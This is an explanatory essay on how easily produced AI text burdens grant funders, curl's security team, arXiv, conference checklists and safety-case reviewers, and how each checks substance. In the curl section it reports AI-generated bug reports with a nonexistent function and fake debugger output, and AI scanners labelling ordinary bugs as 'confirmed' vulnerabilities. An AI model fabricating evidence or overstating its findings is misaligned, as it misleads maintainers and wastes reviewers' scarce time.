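Funders publish their criteria so that applicants know what to address, but a language model can use the same criteria to write a proposal. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), argued that AI agents make this a new kind of problem. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* explains that an agent can combine the grant criteria with earlier successful proposals and a researcher's own publications to produce ideas and complete applications, and can also review and improve its drafts. Rees said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* that the marginal cost of an application "falls to zero".

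RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* reports that applications have risen 57% since ChatGPT's launch at the 12 funders whose data Rees and Wilsdon used. They acknowledge that nobody can yet say exactly how much of the rise AI caused. Tighter funding is another reason for the pressure on British funders, according to Salmon (2026) in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*. Rees and Wilsdon predict that if the trend continues, reviewers will face so many high-quality proposals that they will have to make "largely arbitrary choices", according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*.

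That prediction covers two different situations. If AI helps many people plan good research, funders who choose arbitrarily among the proposals waste effort but still fund good research. But they will often fund empty proposals if the proposals only look equally good.

An AI writing tool may need little input to draft a grant application. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), an Australian researcher describes giving one the criteria for a national medical grant, advice on good applications, a title and an aim. After about twenty further prompts and two hours, the application was nearly finished. The title and aim came from one of the researcher's own failed applications, which had got bogged down in "what ifs", whereas the AI version was clear and confident. Those doubts may have been the most useful part of the original for judging feasibility,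 because they came from someone who had thought about doing the work.

No panel scored that application. By contrast, the Humboldt Foundation's *The use of generative AI* (2025) reports that AI systems could not independently develop a convincing proposal in the German foundation's own tests. Both accounts may be right, because those tests took place at least a year ago and the Australian tool started from a human idea. NIH's criteria on sample size and analysis plans are demanding, but a reviewer can mostly judge only whether the stated plan is coherent, and a model can write a coherent plan for a laboratory that has no access to the patients it needs.

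### Proposals that resemble earlier winners

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, had access to unsuccessful proposals, which are normally confidential. They collected about 5,700 submissions from two large American universities to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), with requested start dates between 2021 and 2025. They also analysed the abstracts of 131,000 public awards from the same years. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, then used the differences in word frequencies between the two versions to estimate the share of AI-modified sentences in later abstracts. From 2023 the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and the other with about 10% to 15% of sentences modified.

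The researchers next measured how far each abstract's content was from that of projects the same agency had funded in the previous year. The same investigator's proposals tended to be closer to recent winners when they involved more AI use. Going from light to heavy AI use (the 25th to the 75th percentile) corresponded to a drop in an award's distinctiveness rank of about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. Shared phrasing doesn't seem to explain this, because having a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed their distinctiveness. But investigators may use AI more for their safer projects, so the study does not show that AI made anyone's ideas more conventional.

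The same increase in AI use was associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding at NIH, but had no significant link to funding at NSF. NIH awards with heavier AI use also led to about 5% more publications in the first year or two, but not to significantly more highly cited ones. NSF awards again showed no link.

Publication counts are the closest thing in this study to a test for empty proposals. If AI had been helping empty proposals pass NIH review, the funded projects should have produced fewer papers. The test is weak, since an established laboratory can publish something whatever its proposal said, and researchers who won federal grants are a poor guide to applicants with no laboratory. Qian and colleagues also measured only abstracts, and reviewers assessed most of the NIH proposals before the simplified framework took effect. Still, the results give no sign that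 AI-heavy proposals from established researchers are emptier than their other proposals. They suggest instead that funders may end up supporting a narrower range of ideas.

### Limits, bans and interviews

NIH responded to the volume of applications before it had evidence of this kind. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), it had seen investigators submit unusually large numbers of applications, in some cases more than 40 in a single round. Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, it accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator and refuses to consider any that AI has substantially developed. The limit affects few applicants, since only 1.3% submitted more than six in 2024, and it still allows an investigator to submit six empty proposals.

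The authorship rule depends largely on applicants' honesty. Investigators at the University of California, San Francisco must certify that AI did not substantially develop their application, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. A similar declaration soon failed at the software project curl.

NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open internet technology, at first allowed moderate AI use if applicants documented it. On 20 October 2026, after processing thousands of applications under that policy, NLnet (2026) banned the use of generative AI for writing proposals, except to support accessibility needs. Michiel Leenaars, its director of strategy, called the results "underwhelming and overwhelming at the same time". Proposals involving AI were on the whole much weaker than those the foundation was used to, and experts found them exhausting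 to read.

NLnet had tried to accommodate AI and is drawing on direct experience, but it published no figures. Its announcement doesn't show how many good proposals used AI, or whether the weak applicants would have written better ones without it. The ban may still save time by discouraging people who would otherwise send a proposal in minutes. But honest applicants are the most likely to obey it, and some of them may have had good projects and poor English.

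The Humboldt Foundation chose nearly the opposite policy. It allows applicants to use AI without disclosing it, and considers detection unreliable. Instead, it gives weight to an applicant's career and key publications, and asks the researchers who will host the applicant to describe how they came into contact with the applicant and the proposal. An applicant who wanted to fake this account would need the host's help.

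UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, announced the broadest set of changes. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, and UKRI introduced eight measures from October 2026:

- limits on applications to competitions where it expects high demand
- larger and longer awards for government priorities
- more freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess proposals
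- in-person verification, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards
- more distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals
- a test of initial triage by staff, who could reject proposals without outside review
- a trial of weighted criteria
- a retrospective trial comparing AI assessments of old applications with the decisions that people made

Limits on applications often shift the work of selection. If a university may submit only one proposal, it has to choose among its own researchers first. Salmon cites an earlier review for UKRI, which warned that universities may have less experience of selection and choose badly. The funder has no record of a sound proposal rejected inside a university, so the loss is even harder to detect than when the funder rejects one itself. Larger awards reduce the number of competitions, but they also make winning more valuable,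 so applicants have more reason to polish their proposals or invent claims.

An interview is a better test of substance. Applicants who understand their project can explain what will happen if recruitment is slow, whoever wrote the proposal, while someone who submitted a chatbot's plan unread will struggle. But an interview takes several people's time, and a confident talker may impress the panel without saying anything of substance, as Dr Fox, an actor, impressed an expert audience with a meaningless lecture. UKRI has reserved interviews for higher-risk awards and has not reported results.

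### Triage by AI

The trouble with using AI to read the extra proposals became clear that September. CRANE, a UKRI-funded cybersecurity network, had used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a funding call before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October that the network had promised to review all the applications again after a backlash from academics. Comparing the new decisions with the AI's would show how many good proposals the tool had rejected, provided the new reviewers did not know its decisions.

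Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested AI scoring on 2,267 real UKRI applications from 2023. They gave six models the published criteria and compared the models' scores with those of the original reviewers. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, which is fairly close to the reviewers' own low correlation with one another (0.24). Panel members agreed more closely (0.38), but they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which probably made their own scores more similar.

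The model's correlation with the reviewers' average score was 0.26. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a funder that used such a model to discard half its proposals would lose about a third of the reviewers' top tenth and keep about a third of their bottom tenth. A single human reviewer making the same cut would lose about a quarter of the top tenth, as judged by the average score of three colleagues. Relying on one reader is therefore risky even if the reader is human, and the case for AI triage depends heavily on what happens to proposals that receive a low score.

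These figures may underestimate what AI can do. Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model that could run in UKRI's secure computing environment, is far weaker than the best current systems. It also received only two sections of each application, on the project's vision and approach.

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) tested language models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The same model agreed more closely with experts when it saw only the title and summary (a correlation of 0.33) than when it saw the full text (0.24). The sample is small, so the difference may be due to chance. But if a model can match experts that well without reading the plan, it may be recognising promising topics rather than testing whether the plan would work, and an empty proposal on a promising topic could score well.

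The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses AI more cautiously. Its models pick out the lowest-scoring proposals, and two human experts then quickly review each one. The foundation rejects a proposal without full review only if the AI and both experts consider it weak. This is the reverse of an all-must-pass rule, since one favourable judgement is enough to earn a full review. It should protect the sound-pass rate but lower the catch rate. Sandström and Thelwall report that it has only slightly reduced the number of reviews needed.

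### What kind of filter each funder chose

The table classifies these responses. A tighter form changes which answers applicants must give or how much each answer counts. A check on substance tests an answer against something outside the text. Other measures change only who reads a proposal or how quickly.

| Funder | Measure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Six applications a year | Volume limit |
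| NIH | No applications substantially developed by AI | Authorship rule |
| NLnet | No AI-written proposals | Authorship rule |
| Humboldt Foundation | Host's account of the applicant and proposal | Check on substance |
| UKRI | Limits on applications in popular competitions | Volume limit |
| UKRI | Larger, longer awards | Volume limit, indirectly |
| UKRI | Interviews for higher-risk awards | Check on substance |
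| UKRI | Weighted criteria (trial) | Tighter form |
| UKRI | Triage by staff (test) | Change of reader, unless staff check claims |
| UKRI | Distributed peer review | Change of reader |
| UKRI | AI-assisted assessment (retrospective trial) | Change of reader |
| UKRI | Freedom to choose assessment methods | Depends on the method |
| CRANE | AI triage | Change of reader |

Only two of the thirteen measures clearly check substance, and only one tightens requirements on the form of proposals. Most reduce the number of proposals, restrict who or what may write them, or introduce other ways of reading them. Salmon notes that UKRI had been preparing some of its measures for a long time, so not all of them are responses to AI. But the pattern is consistent with text becoming easy to produce, since checking substance takes time that funders are short of.

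When funders do check, they mostly check people, because they can question an applicant or a host but can't verify a result that doesn't exist yet. According to Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use*, Rees and Wilsdon want funders to go further and rely less on written proposals and more on the past performance of investigators and their teams. A publication record is much harder to invent than a plan, but it takes years and money to build.

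### Worthwhile projects that are not ready

In *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (2026), Christoph Trattner and Emily LaRosa of the University of Bergen object that such criteria can lead panels to reject good research questions because nobody has funded the preparation. They imagine two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One works on a widely used English-language system and already has data, measures and early results. The other works on a language with few speakers, for which there is no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news industry. A panel could reasonably consider the English project more feasible. If panels keep making that choice, the lack of earlier research on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied.

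Trattner and LaRosa expect AI to make this worse. As polished prose becomes less informative, panels may rely more on preliminary data, partnerships and past results, which partly reflect earlier funding. They cite a 2018 study of Dutch early-career researchers with nearly identical review scores. Those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed one. Part of the gap arose because those who missed out applied less often. The study did not find that research the first grant made possible explained the winners' advantage.

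Rees and Wilsdon recognise this danger and suggest protections such as ring-fenced money. Trattner and LaRosa reply that protecting particular groups of applicants doesn't explain how a researcher builds the record that reviewers will reward. They propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by the uncertainty the work resolves. NIH's framework offers a partial answer: where feasibility is uncertain, reviewers should consider whether the potential for major advances balances the risk. This protects unready projects, but it relies on broad judgment that applicants can exploit with ambitious but empty proposals.

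The objection is strongest against requirements for evidence that only well-funded applicants can have. It applies less to requirements for specifics, because applicants whose projects aren't ready can still be specific about what is missing. An applicant to the water fund might not know how many wells are contaminated, but could ask for £900 to test a sample of 50 by June and name the person who would do it. This application would fail if the fund required the number of contaminated wells. It would pass if applicants could instead name what they don't know and say how they would find out and what that would cost, while an application that offered only "community partnerships" would still fail. A chatbot could write a list of unknowns too, but a fund that pays £900 for 50 test results risks little money and can soon see whether they arrive.

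## Bug reports, code and papers that must carry their own evidence

A water fund that pays £900 for 50 test results has to wait until June to learn whether anyone tested the wells. A software project can often find out the same day, because someone who reports a fault can attach a script that makes the program fail on the reader's own computer. Preprint servers, conferences and safety regulators also ask for evidence, but theirs is usually harder to test. Their rules reach different levels:

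- Evidence named: the text mentions a script, a dataset, a test or a reference.
- Evidence that exists: someone other than the author can find it or run it.
- Evidence that supports the claim: what it shows is a good reason to believe what the author says.

A citation can name evidence that doesn't exist, such as a paper nobody wrote. It can also name a real paper that found the opposite of what is claimed, in which case the evidence exists but doesn't support the claim.

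### What a bug report asks for

Most bug-report templates ask for the affected version, the steps that reproduce the problem, the result the reporter expected and the result they got. A real flaw in curl, the data-transfer tool, fits the template well. Curl is supposed to refuse a cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores with its visitors, if the cookie would apply to every address ending in .co.uk. A complete report would have looked roughly like this:

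- Version: the last release before 8.21.0, which contains the fix.
- Steps: connect to "example.co.uk.", with a full stop after the name, and have the server set a cookie for "co.uk."
- Expected: curl refuses the cookie.
- Observed: curl stores it and later sends it to other sites with that ending.

A report could also describe the same flaw as "insufficient validation in curl's cookie handling allows attackers to bypass critical domain protections". That sentence is true, but a maintainer would have to search nearly 180,000 lines of code for the mistake, and if there were none, wouldn't know when to stop looking. Following the steps settles the matter quickly, because curl either stores the cookie or doesn't. The maintainer also runs them on their own copy of curl, which the reporter can't tamper with.

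In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), a guide on his blog, curl's founder and lead developer Daniel Stenberg asks for a self-contained script that reproduces the flaw, the version tested, the earliest version affected and, if possible, a fix. If the reporter leaves out the script, the project has to write one, because it needs the script to test the fix. The guide also asks reporters to write the first paragraph in their own words, because someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it.

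### How invented reports overwhelmed curl

Curl began paying for security reports in April 2019. By the time it stopped, it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Of the first 477 reports, about 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither. Stenberg was not very worried about the 65% at the time, because the worst reports took only minutes to dismiss. Long, good-looking reports that described no real bug were harder to disprove.

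In May 2025 curl received a bug report about HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts that the report came with a proof of concept, a description of the test setup and output from a debugger, a program for inspecting other programs as they run. But the function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Harry Sintonen, who had earned more of curl's bounties than anyone else, pointed out in *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone* that the report looked convincing at a glance but was vague about the actual steps. The report included something for nearly every kind of evidence a maintainer could want, so a template that only checked for completed fields would have accepted it.

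By July 2025, about 5% of the reports curl had received that year described genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg put the share of obvious AI junk at about 20%, so most of the failed reports were not obviously AI-written, although he suspected AI in many of those too. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, and some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl. Even if three people spent only half an hour each, the team would have spent 30 working hours for every real flaw it found, compared with ten at the earlier rate of 15%.

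The project tried several rules before it gave up on payments. It required reporters to declare their use of AI, but that soon stopped working. It also banned offenders, and HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reputation scores of people who sent bad ones, but people could avoid both penalties by opening a new account the next day. Brockmeier reports that public shaming worked to some degree. These measures all addressed the reporter's conduct or identity, and none made it harder to describe an invented flaw.

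At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bug bounties. Stenberg suspected that money explained much of the problem. But HackerOne's figures show that reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, other open-source projects that paid bounties, stayed roughly flat or fell slightly over the same year. Payment alone therefore can't have caused curl's surge in reports, although it may have contributed.

Reports then almost stopped for a few weeks, but curl had also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and the reports came back in greater numbers. By May there was more than one a day, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). But these reports were much better, and the share of real vulnerabilities was back to its level before the AI junk. Ending the bounty may have helped, but maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox,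 Python and more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better AI tools are probably the main cause, since these projects can hardly all have cancelled a bounty that winter.

### Correct reports from AI

Some people have urged Stenberg to discard every report that involves AI. He replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed. The first accurate AI-assisted report he knows of arrived in August 2025, while curl was receiving large numbers of junk reports. It came from a Google team whose AI agent searches for security flaws. A few weeks later, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser, and about 50 led to fixes.

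A ban on AI would have rejected those reports along with the fake HTTP/3 one. A reproduction test can separate them, because a script gives the same result whoever wrote it. The test also stays useful as AI improves, unlike tailored cover letters on Freelancer.com. Writing a script that triggers the flaw used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting it, and Stenberg now says it takes a prompt or two. That makes reporting much easier for someone who has found a real flaw, but someone who hasn't still can't produce such a script.

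The best example came in September 2026, when Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Her report included a packaged environment in which the curl team could watch the attack happen, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. It was the first flaw the team had rated as high severity since 2023. A reader judging by overall impression might have found the fake HTTP/3 report just as alarming.

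### When the script works but the claim is wrong

A script can show that curl misbehaves without showing that the misbehaviour is a security problem. In November 2026 the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, with scripts to reproduce them. The team's verdicts appear in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
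| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner was right that something was wrong in 41 of 45 cases, but right that it was a vulnerability in only five. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. But the pattern was similar in May, when Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl and the team accepted one. Three of the others were shortcomings that the documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

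The team needs a definition of a vulnerability to judge whether a script supports the claim. Curl's disclosure policy partly defines the term by listing what normally doesn't count, including small memory leaks, transfers that never end and problems that arise only when a programmer ignores the documentation. A reporter can read the list in a few minutes, and a maintainer can cite an entry instead of arguing each case. Some cases still require judgment, such as whether a leak is small.

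A working script also doesn't show that a problem matters. Stenberg says that AI tools often find strange combinations of options that no user has ever tried. Each real flaw still needs a fix and a public notice, and by his latest count eleven bugs found by the scanner were waiting for attention. By summer the team was so tired that it refused all security reports throughout July. Since 26 October it has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and repair them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, which the project accepts in order to cope with the work.

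### Code that machines test first

Curl has had far less trouble with proposed code changes than with security reports. About 200 automated jobs test every proposed change, and people don't need to look at it until the jobs pass. The tests use computing time but almost no human attention, and the project had already built them to catch its own programmers' mistakes. They can't check whether a change is useful or easy to maintain, so people still review whatever passes.

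Other projects have restricted contributions. *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping* (2026) notes that the drawing-software project tldraw stopped accepting code changes from outsiders. This blocks every bad change from outsiders, but also every sound one. In August 2025, the terminal program Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose AI help. In January 2026, it restricted AI-written changes to problems its maintainers had already accepted as worth solving. This rule at least ties each AI-written change to something outside the contributor's own text. Neither project seems to have published how many good or bad changes its rule kept out.

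### arXiv's rules on papers

A paper rarely includes evidence as decisive as a script that makes curl fail. *Flooded Zones Part 1* repeats the story of Raphael Wimmer, a German researcher who used an AI tool to write up an experiment he had never performed, which took him 54 seconds. A moderator would need far longer to find out that the experiment hadn't happened.

arXiv has tightened its rules in four steps. At the end of October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains. Gault (2026) describes the other three. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to obtain an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year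 bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output, and in October it limited everyone to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time.

The rule on review articles relies on journals to check them. This takes arXiv little effort, but a sound review has to wait for a journal, and the check is only as careful as the journal's reading. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (Antoniak, 2026) tested the reasoning behind the rule with two methods of detecting AI text. AI writing was more common in reviews, but there were almost six times as many AI-written papers of other kinds. The rule could also halve the number of papers in the section on computers and society, where reviews and position papers are unusually common. It therefore misses most AI-written papers while delaying many that people wrote. The study did not measure how many papers of either kind were empty.

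arXiv's bans come closest to a test of evidence. arXiv imposes them only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a language model wrote, according to 404 Media. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note to replace the numbers in a table with real ones. Thomas Dietterich, a senior arXiv volunteer, argued that after such a discovery "we can't trust anything in the paper".

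That is a reasonable inference about the author's care. But accurate references don't show that a paper is sound, since authors can check every reference in a paper about an experiment they never did. The rule tests whether references exist, not whether they support the claims they are cited for. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from AI tools built for academic searching. These tools almost never invent a paper, because they retrieve real ones and use ordinary code to verify each citation, but they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. If more authors switch to such tools, arXiv will find fewer invented references, but the papers won't necessarily be sounder.

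The ban may be more effective than curl's bans were, because a curl reporter could open another account, whereas a new arXiv author now needs an endorsement. The penalty can also outlast the year. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that some returning authors can submit only work that has already passed peer review, typically for their first three submissions. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, although it won't suspend every member of a collaboration of thousands.

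Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught, which is less certain. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to police it at scale. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection program and reader complaints. Sigurðsson says that each new tool takes work to test and install, then stays useful only briefly because AI improves and authors adapt. The number of papers held for closer inspection has risen even faster than the rejection rate, which gives volunteer moderators more work.

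Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October 2026, the month the cap was announced, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the cap works, and the total doesn't show how many of the papers were empty.

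### Checklists that authors fill in themselves

In 2019 the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist that asked authors whether their paper described its data, its settings and the variation between runs. Authors now answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", usually with a short justification. The organisers reject a paper that omits the checklist but accept an honest "no" with a good reason, so authors must complete the checklist but don't have to supply all the evidence it covers.

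The checklist seems to have encouraged researchers to share their code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported that the proportion of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. NeurIPS introduced a policy encouraging code sharing at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

Authors have a reason to answer "yes" whether or not it is true. In 2023 Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge analysed 10,405 responses to a similar checklist at conferences on language processing, and found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This is probably partly because better papers meet more of the requirements, but an author who wants to be accepted may conclude that answering "yes" improves the odds.

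Few studies have checked such answers against the facts. In a randomised trial that Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues published in 2019, *PLOS ONE* asked some researchers submitting animal studies to complete a checklist of details that papers should report. The trial covered 1,689 manuscripts. The request clearly improved the reporting of only one item, how the animals were housed and kept. No paper in either group reported every item, even when a completed checklist accompanied it.

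A promise to share data is easier to test, because anyone can ask for the data. In 2022, Mirko Gabelica and colleagues requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical and health papers whose authors had said they were willing to share it. They received it for only 122, about 7%. Many of the others may well have had the data, but a reader who can't get it is not much better able to check the result than if it didn't exist.

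In 2024 Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen tried to rerun Jupyter notebooks, files that combine code with its results, from biomedical papers. They installed the required software for 10,388 notebooks. Of these, 1,203 ran without an error, including 879 that gave the same results as before. Most of the failures probably came from missing files and outdated software, so a rule that rejected every paper whose code failed would discard much sound work.

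Code that runs successfully doesn't prove a paper's result either. If the data is invented, the program will still draw the same graph every time. Curl's maintainers run a reporter's script against their own software, but someone who reruns a paper's code usually runs the author's program on the author's data. An independent test would need fresh data or a new experiment, which can cost as much as the original research.

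Language models can check a paper against its checklist with less effort. At NeurIPS in 2024, Alexander Goldberg and colleagues offered authors an AI assistant that did this before submission, and authors used it on 234 papers. More than 70% of those who answered a survey found it useful. But the researchers showed that fabricated justifications could raise the assistant's scores, because it relied only on the author's text.

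The table compares these rules by the level of evidence they reach and what checking them costs the recipient.

| Rule | Level it reaches | Cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of AI use | None, since it concerns authorship | Little, but there is nothing to check it against |
| Script that reproduces a flaw | Exists, and supports the claim that something misbehaves | Running the script, then expert time to judge whether it is a vulnerability |
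| Automated tests of code | Supports, for the behaviour the tests cover | Computing time, after a large investment in the tests |
| Peer review before arXiv | Whatever level the journal reached | Little for arXiv, hours for the journal's reviewers |
| Ban for invented references | Exists, for the references only | A search for each reference, and a person to confirm the result |
| Author checklist | Named | Comparing each answer with the paper |
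| Data available on request | Named | An email, and often no reply |
| Published code and data | Exists | Installation and repairs, sometimes for days |

### Safety cases

None of those rules asks authors to explain in writing why their evidence supports their claim. Safety engineers do have to explain this. Companies that run railways, nuclear plants or offshore oil platforms often have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A common template divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. For a train, one branch might read:

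- Claim: the train can stop within 900 metres from its top speed.
- Evidence: the records of 30 braking tests.
- Argument: the tests used a full train on wet rails, the worst conditions it will meet in service.

Without the argument, a reader might not think to ask about the rails. If the engineers had tested an empty train on a dry day, their records would not support the claim, and the template gives the reader a specific place to notice this. Writers usually break a claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test, a calculation or an inspection. The reader can then challenge a single link without forming an impression of the whole document.

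But the argument is still text, and people wrote empty safety cases long before chatbots. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case left more than 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. A reader could have found the gaps, but only by checking the status of each hazard.

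Language models can now draft these documents. In 2025, Oluwafemi Odu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo formal descriptions of established patterns for safety cases and similar arguments, and asked them to apply the patterns to particular systems. The models could produce cases that followed the patterns, but they sometimes mishandled the relationships between the parts and did worse than human experts. The researchers recommended using the models only with human involvement.

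The study tested whether the models could write a safety case in the right form, not whether a regulator would notice one without real evidence behind it. Both models are old, and a current one would probably connect the parts more reliably. This could make an empty safety case harder to catch, because a regulator can spot a badly connected argument by reading it, but someone has to ask for the records to find out that a braking test never took place.

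## Preregistration templates compared with free text

A preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses and planned analysis that researchers file before they see any data, whereas a safety case explains evidence that already exists. Some archives provide a nearly blank page for the plan, and others provide a long list of questions. Comparing plans written in the two formats is one of the more direct ways to find out what structure itself adds.

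### How a flexible analysis produces a result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether painting a contaminated pump red makes households switch to another well. She can measure the water they draw or ask them about it, and do so after one month or after six. She can keep every household, drop those with unusual readings, or drop those that own a second pump. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible analyses. If the paint has no effect, and each analysis independently has the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of them finds an effect is

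1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Trying different ones until a result becomes statistically significant is p-hacking, and making up a hypothesis to fit the result is HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). Neither requires dishonesty, because researchers can easily persuade themselves that the analysis that worked was the sensible one.

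A paper may contain real data and precise numbers and still offer much weaker evidence than it appears to. The sentence "We excluded readings more than three standard deviations from the mean" is specific because it allows few interpretations, but a reader can't tell from the paper alone whether the researcher committed to that rule in advance or chose it after trying two others.

### What a template adds

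Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared two formats on OSF, a widely used research archive. The structured one had 26 questions with detailed instructions, and the other gave researchers little guidance. The team drew 53 plans of each kind, then dropped a structured one that its authors had withdrawn. Two coders scored each plan from 0 to 3 on 29 researcher degrees of freedom. For outliers, meaning extreme values, the scores meant:

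- 0: the plan does not mention them.
- 1: it mentions them, but leaves open what counts as an outlier or what happens to it.
- 2: another researcher could apply the rule exactly.
- 3: as for 2, and the plan also rules out any other method.

The median plan averaged 0.81 in the structured format and 0.57 in free text. Bakker and colleagues expressed the difference as Cliff's delta, which comes from comparing every structured plan with every free-text plan:

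delta = share of pairs in which the structured plan scores higher − share in which the free-text plan does

Cliff's delta runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither format tends to score higher. Here it was 0.49, so a randomly chosen structured plan would score higher than a randomly chosen free-text plan about three times in four. That is a large difference by the usual convention, but even the best plan averaged only 1.47 out of 3.

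The table shows the share of plans at each level for five of the choices. The last column combines scores of 2 and 3.

| Choice | Format | Not described | Partly described | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for a positive result | Free text | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| | Structured | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Missing data | Free text | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| | Structured | 29% | 63% | 6% |
| Statistical model | Free text | 38% | 40% | 23% |
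| | Structured | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| Outliers | Free text | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| | Structured | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Software and estimation method | Free text | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| | Structured | 90% | 6% | 4% |

The template tended to improve on free text most where it had a specific question. It had no question about software, and the two formats hardly differed on that topic. But for missing data and the criteria for a positive result, the template mostly replaced omitted answers with partial ones. This still helps a reviewer, because a vague answer is easy to notice under its own heading.

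Five of the 29 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Four favoured the template. The fifth, on blinding (keeping participants or experimenters unaware of who gets which treatment), favoured free text, largely because the coders chose "not applicable" for plans that never mentioned blinding.

The template did not make hypotheses clearer. Two coders reading the same plan counted the same number of hypotheses in only 14% of cases, and agreement was slightly lower for structured plans (13%) than for free text (15%). In an article for the Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, Bakker recalls plans that predicted both a positive and a negative relationship between the same two variables, which lets a researcher claim success whichever way the result comes out.

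A journal that required plans to pass all 29 items would have rejected all 105 plans. Every plan in both groups scored 0 on three items because none explicitly promised to leave additional outcomes out of the main analysis, though many authors probably thought this was too obvious to state.

Researchers chose their own format, so the template may not have caused the whole difference. Bakker and colleagues think it implausible that less committed researchers preferred free text, since they could have skipped preregistration altogether, but they can't rule it out. Researchers who used the structured template were competing for $1,000 prizes, and staff had checked that they had answered every question, so the comparison tests the template together with the prize and the check. The coders could also see which format they were reading.

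### A longer template, and a reviewer

In *Restriction of researcher degrees of freedom* (2025, published in a psychology journal in 2026), Spitzer, Kroeger and Mueller applied the same scoring to plans written with PRP-QUANT, a more extensive template. The 103 PRP-QUANT plans restricted researchers' choices significantly more than the 52 structured plans from the earlier study. The 29 PRP-QUANT plans that had been peer reviewed were more restrictive than the 74 that had not.

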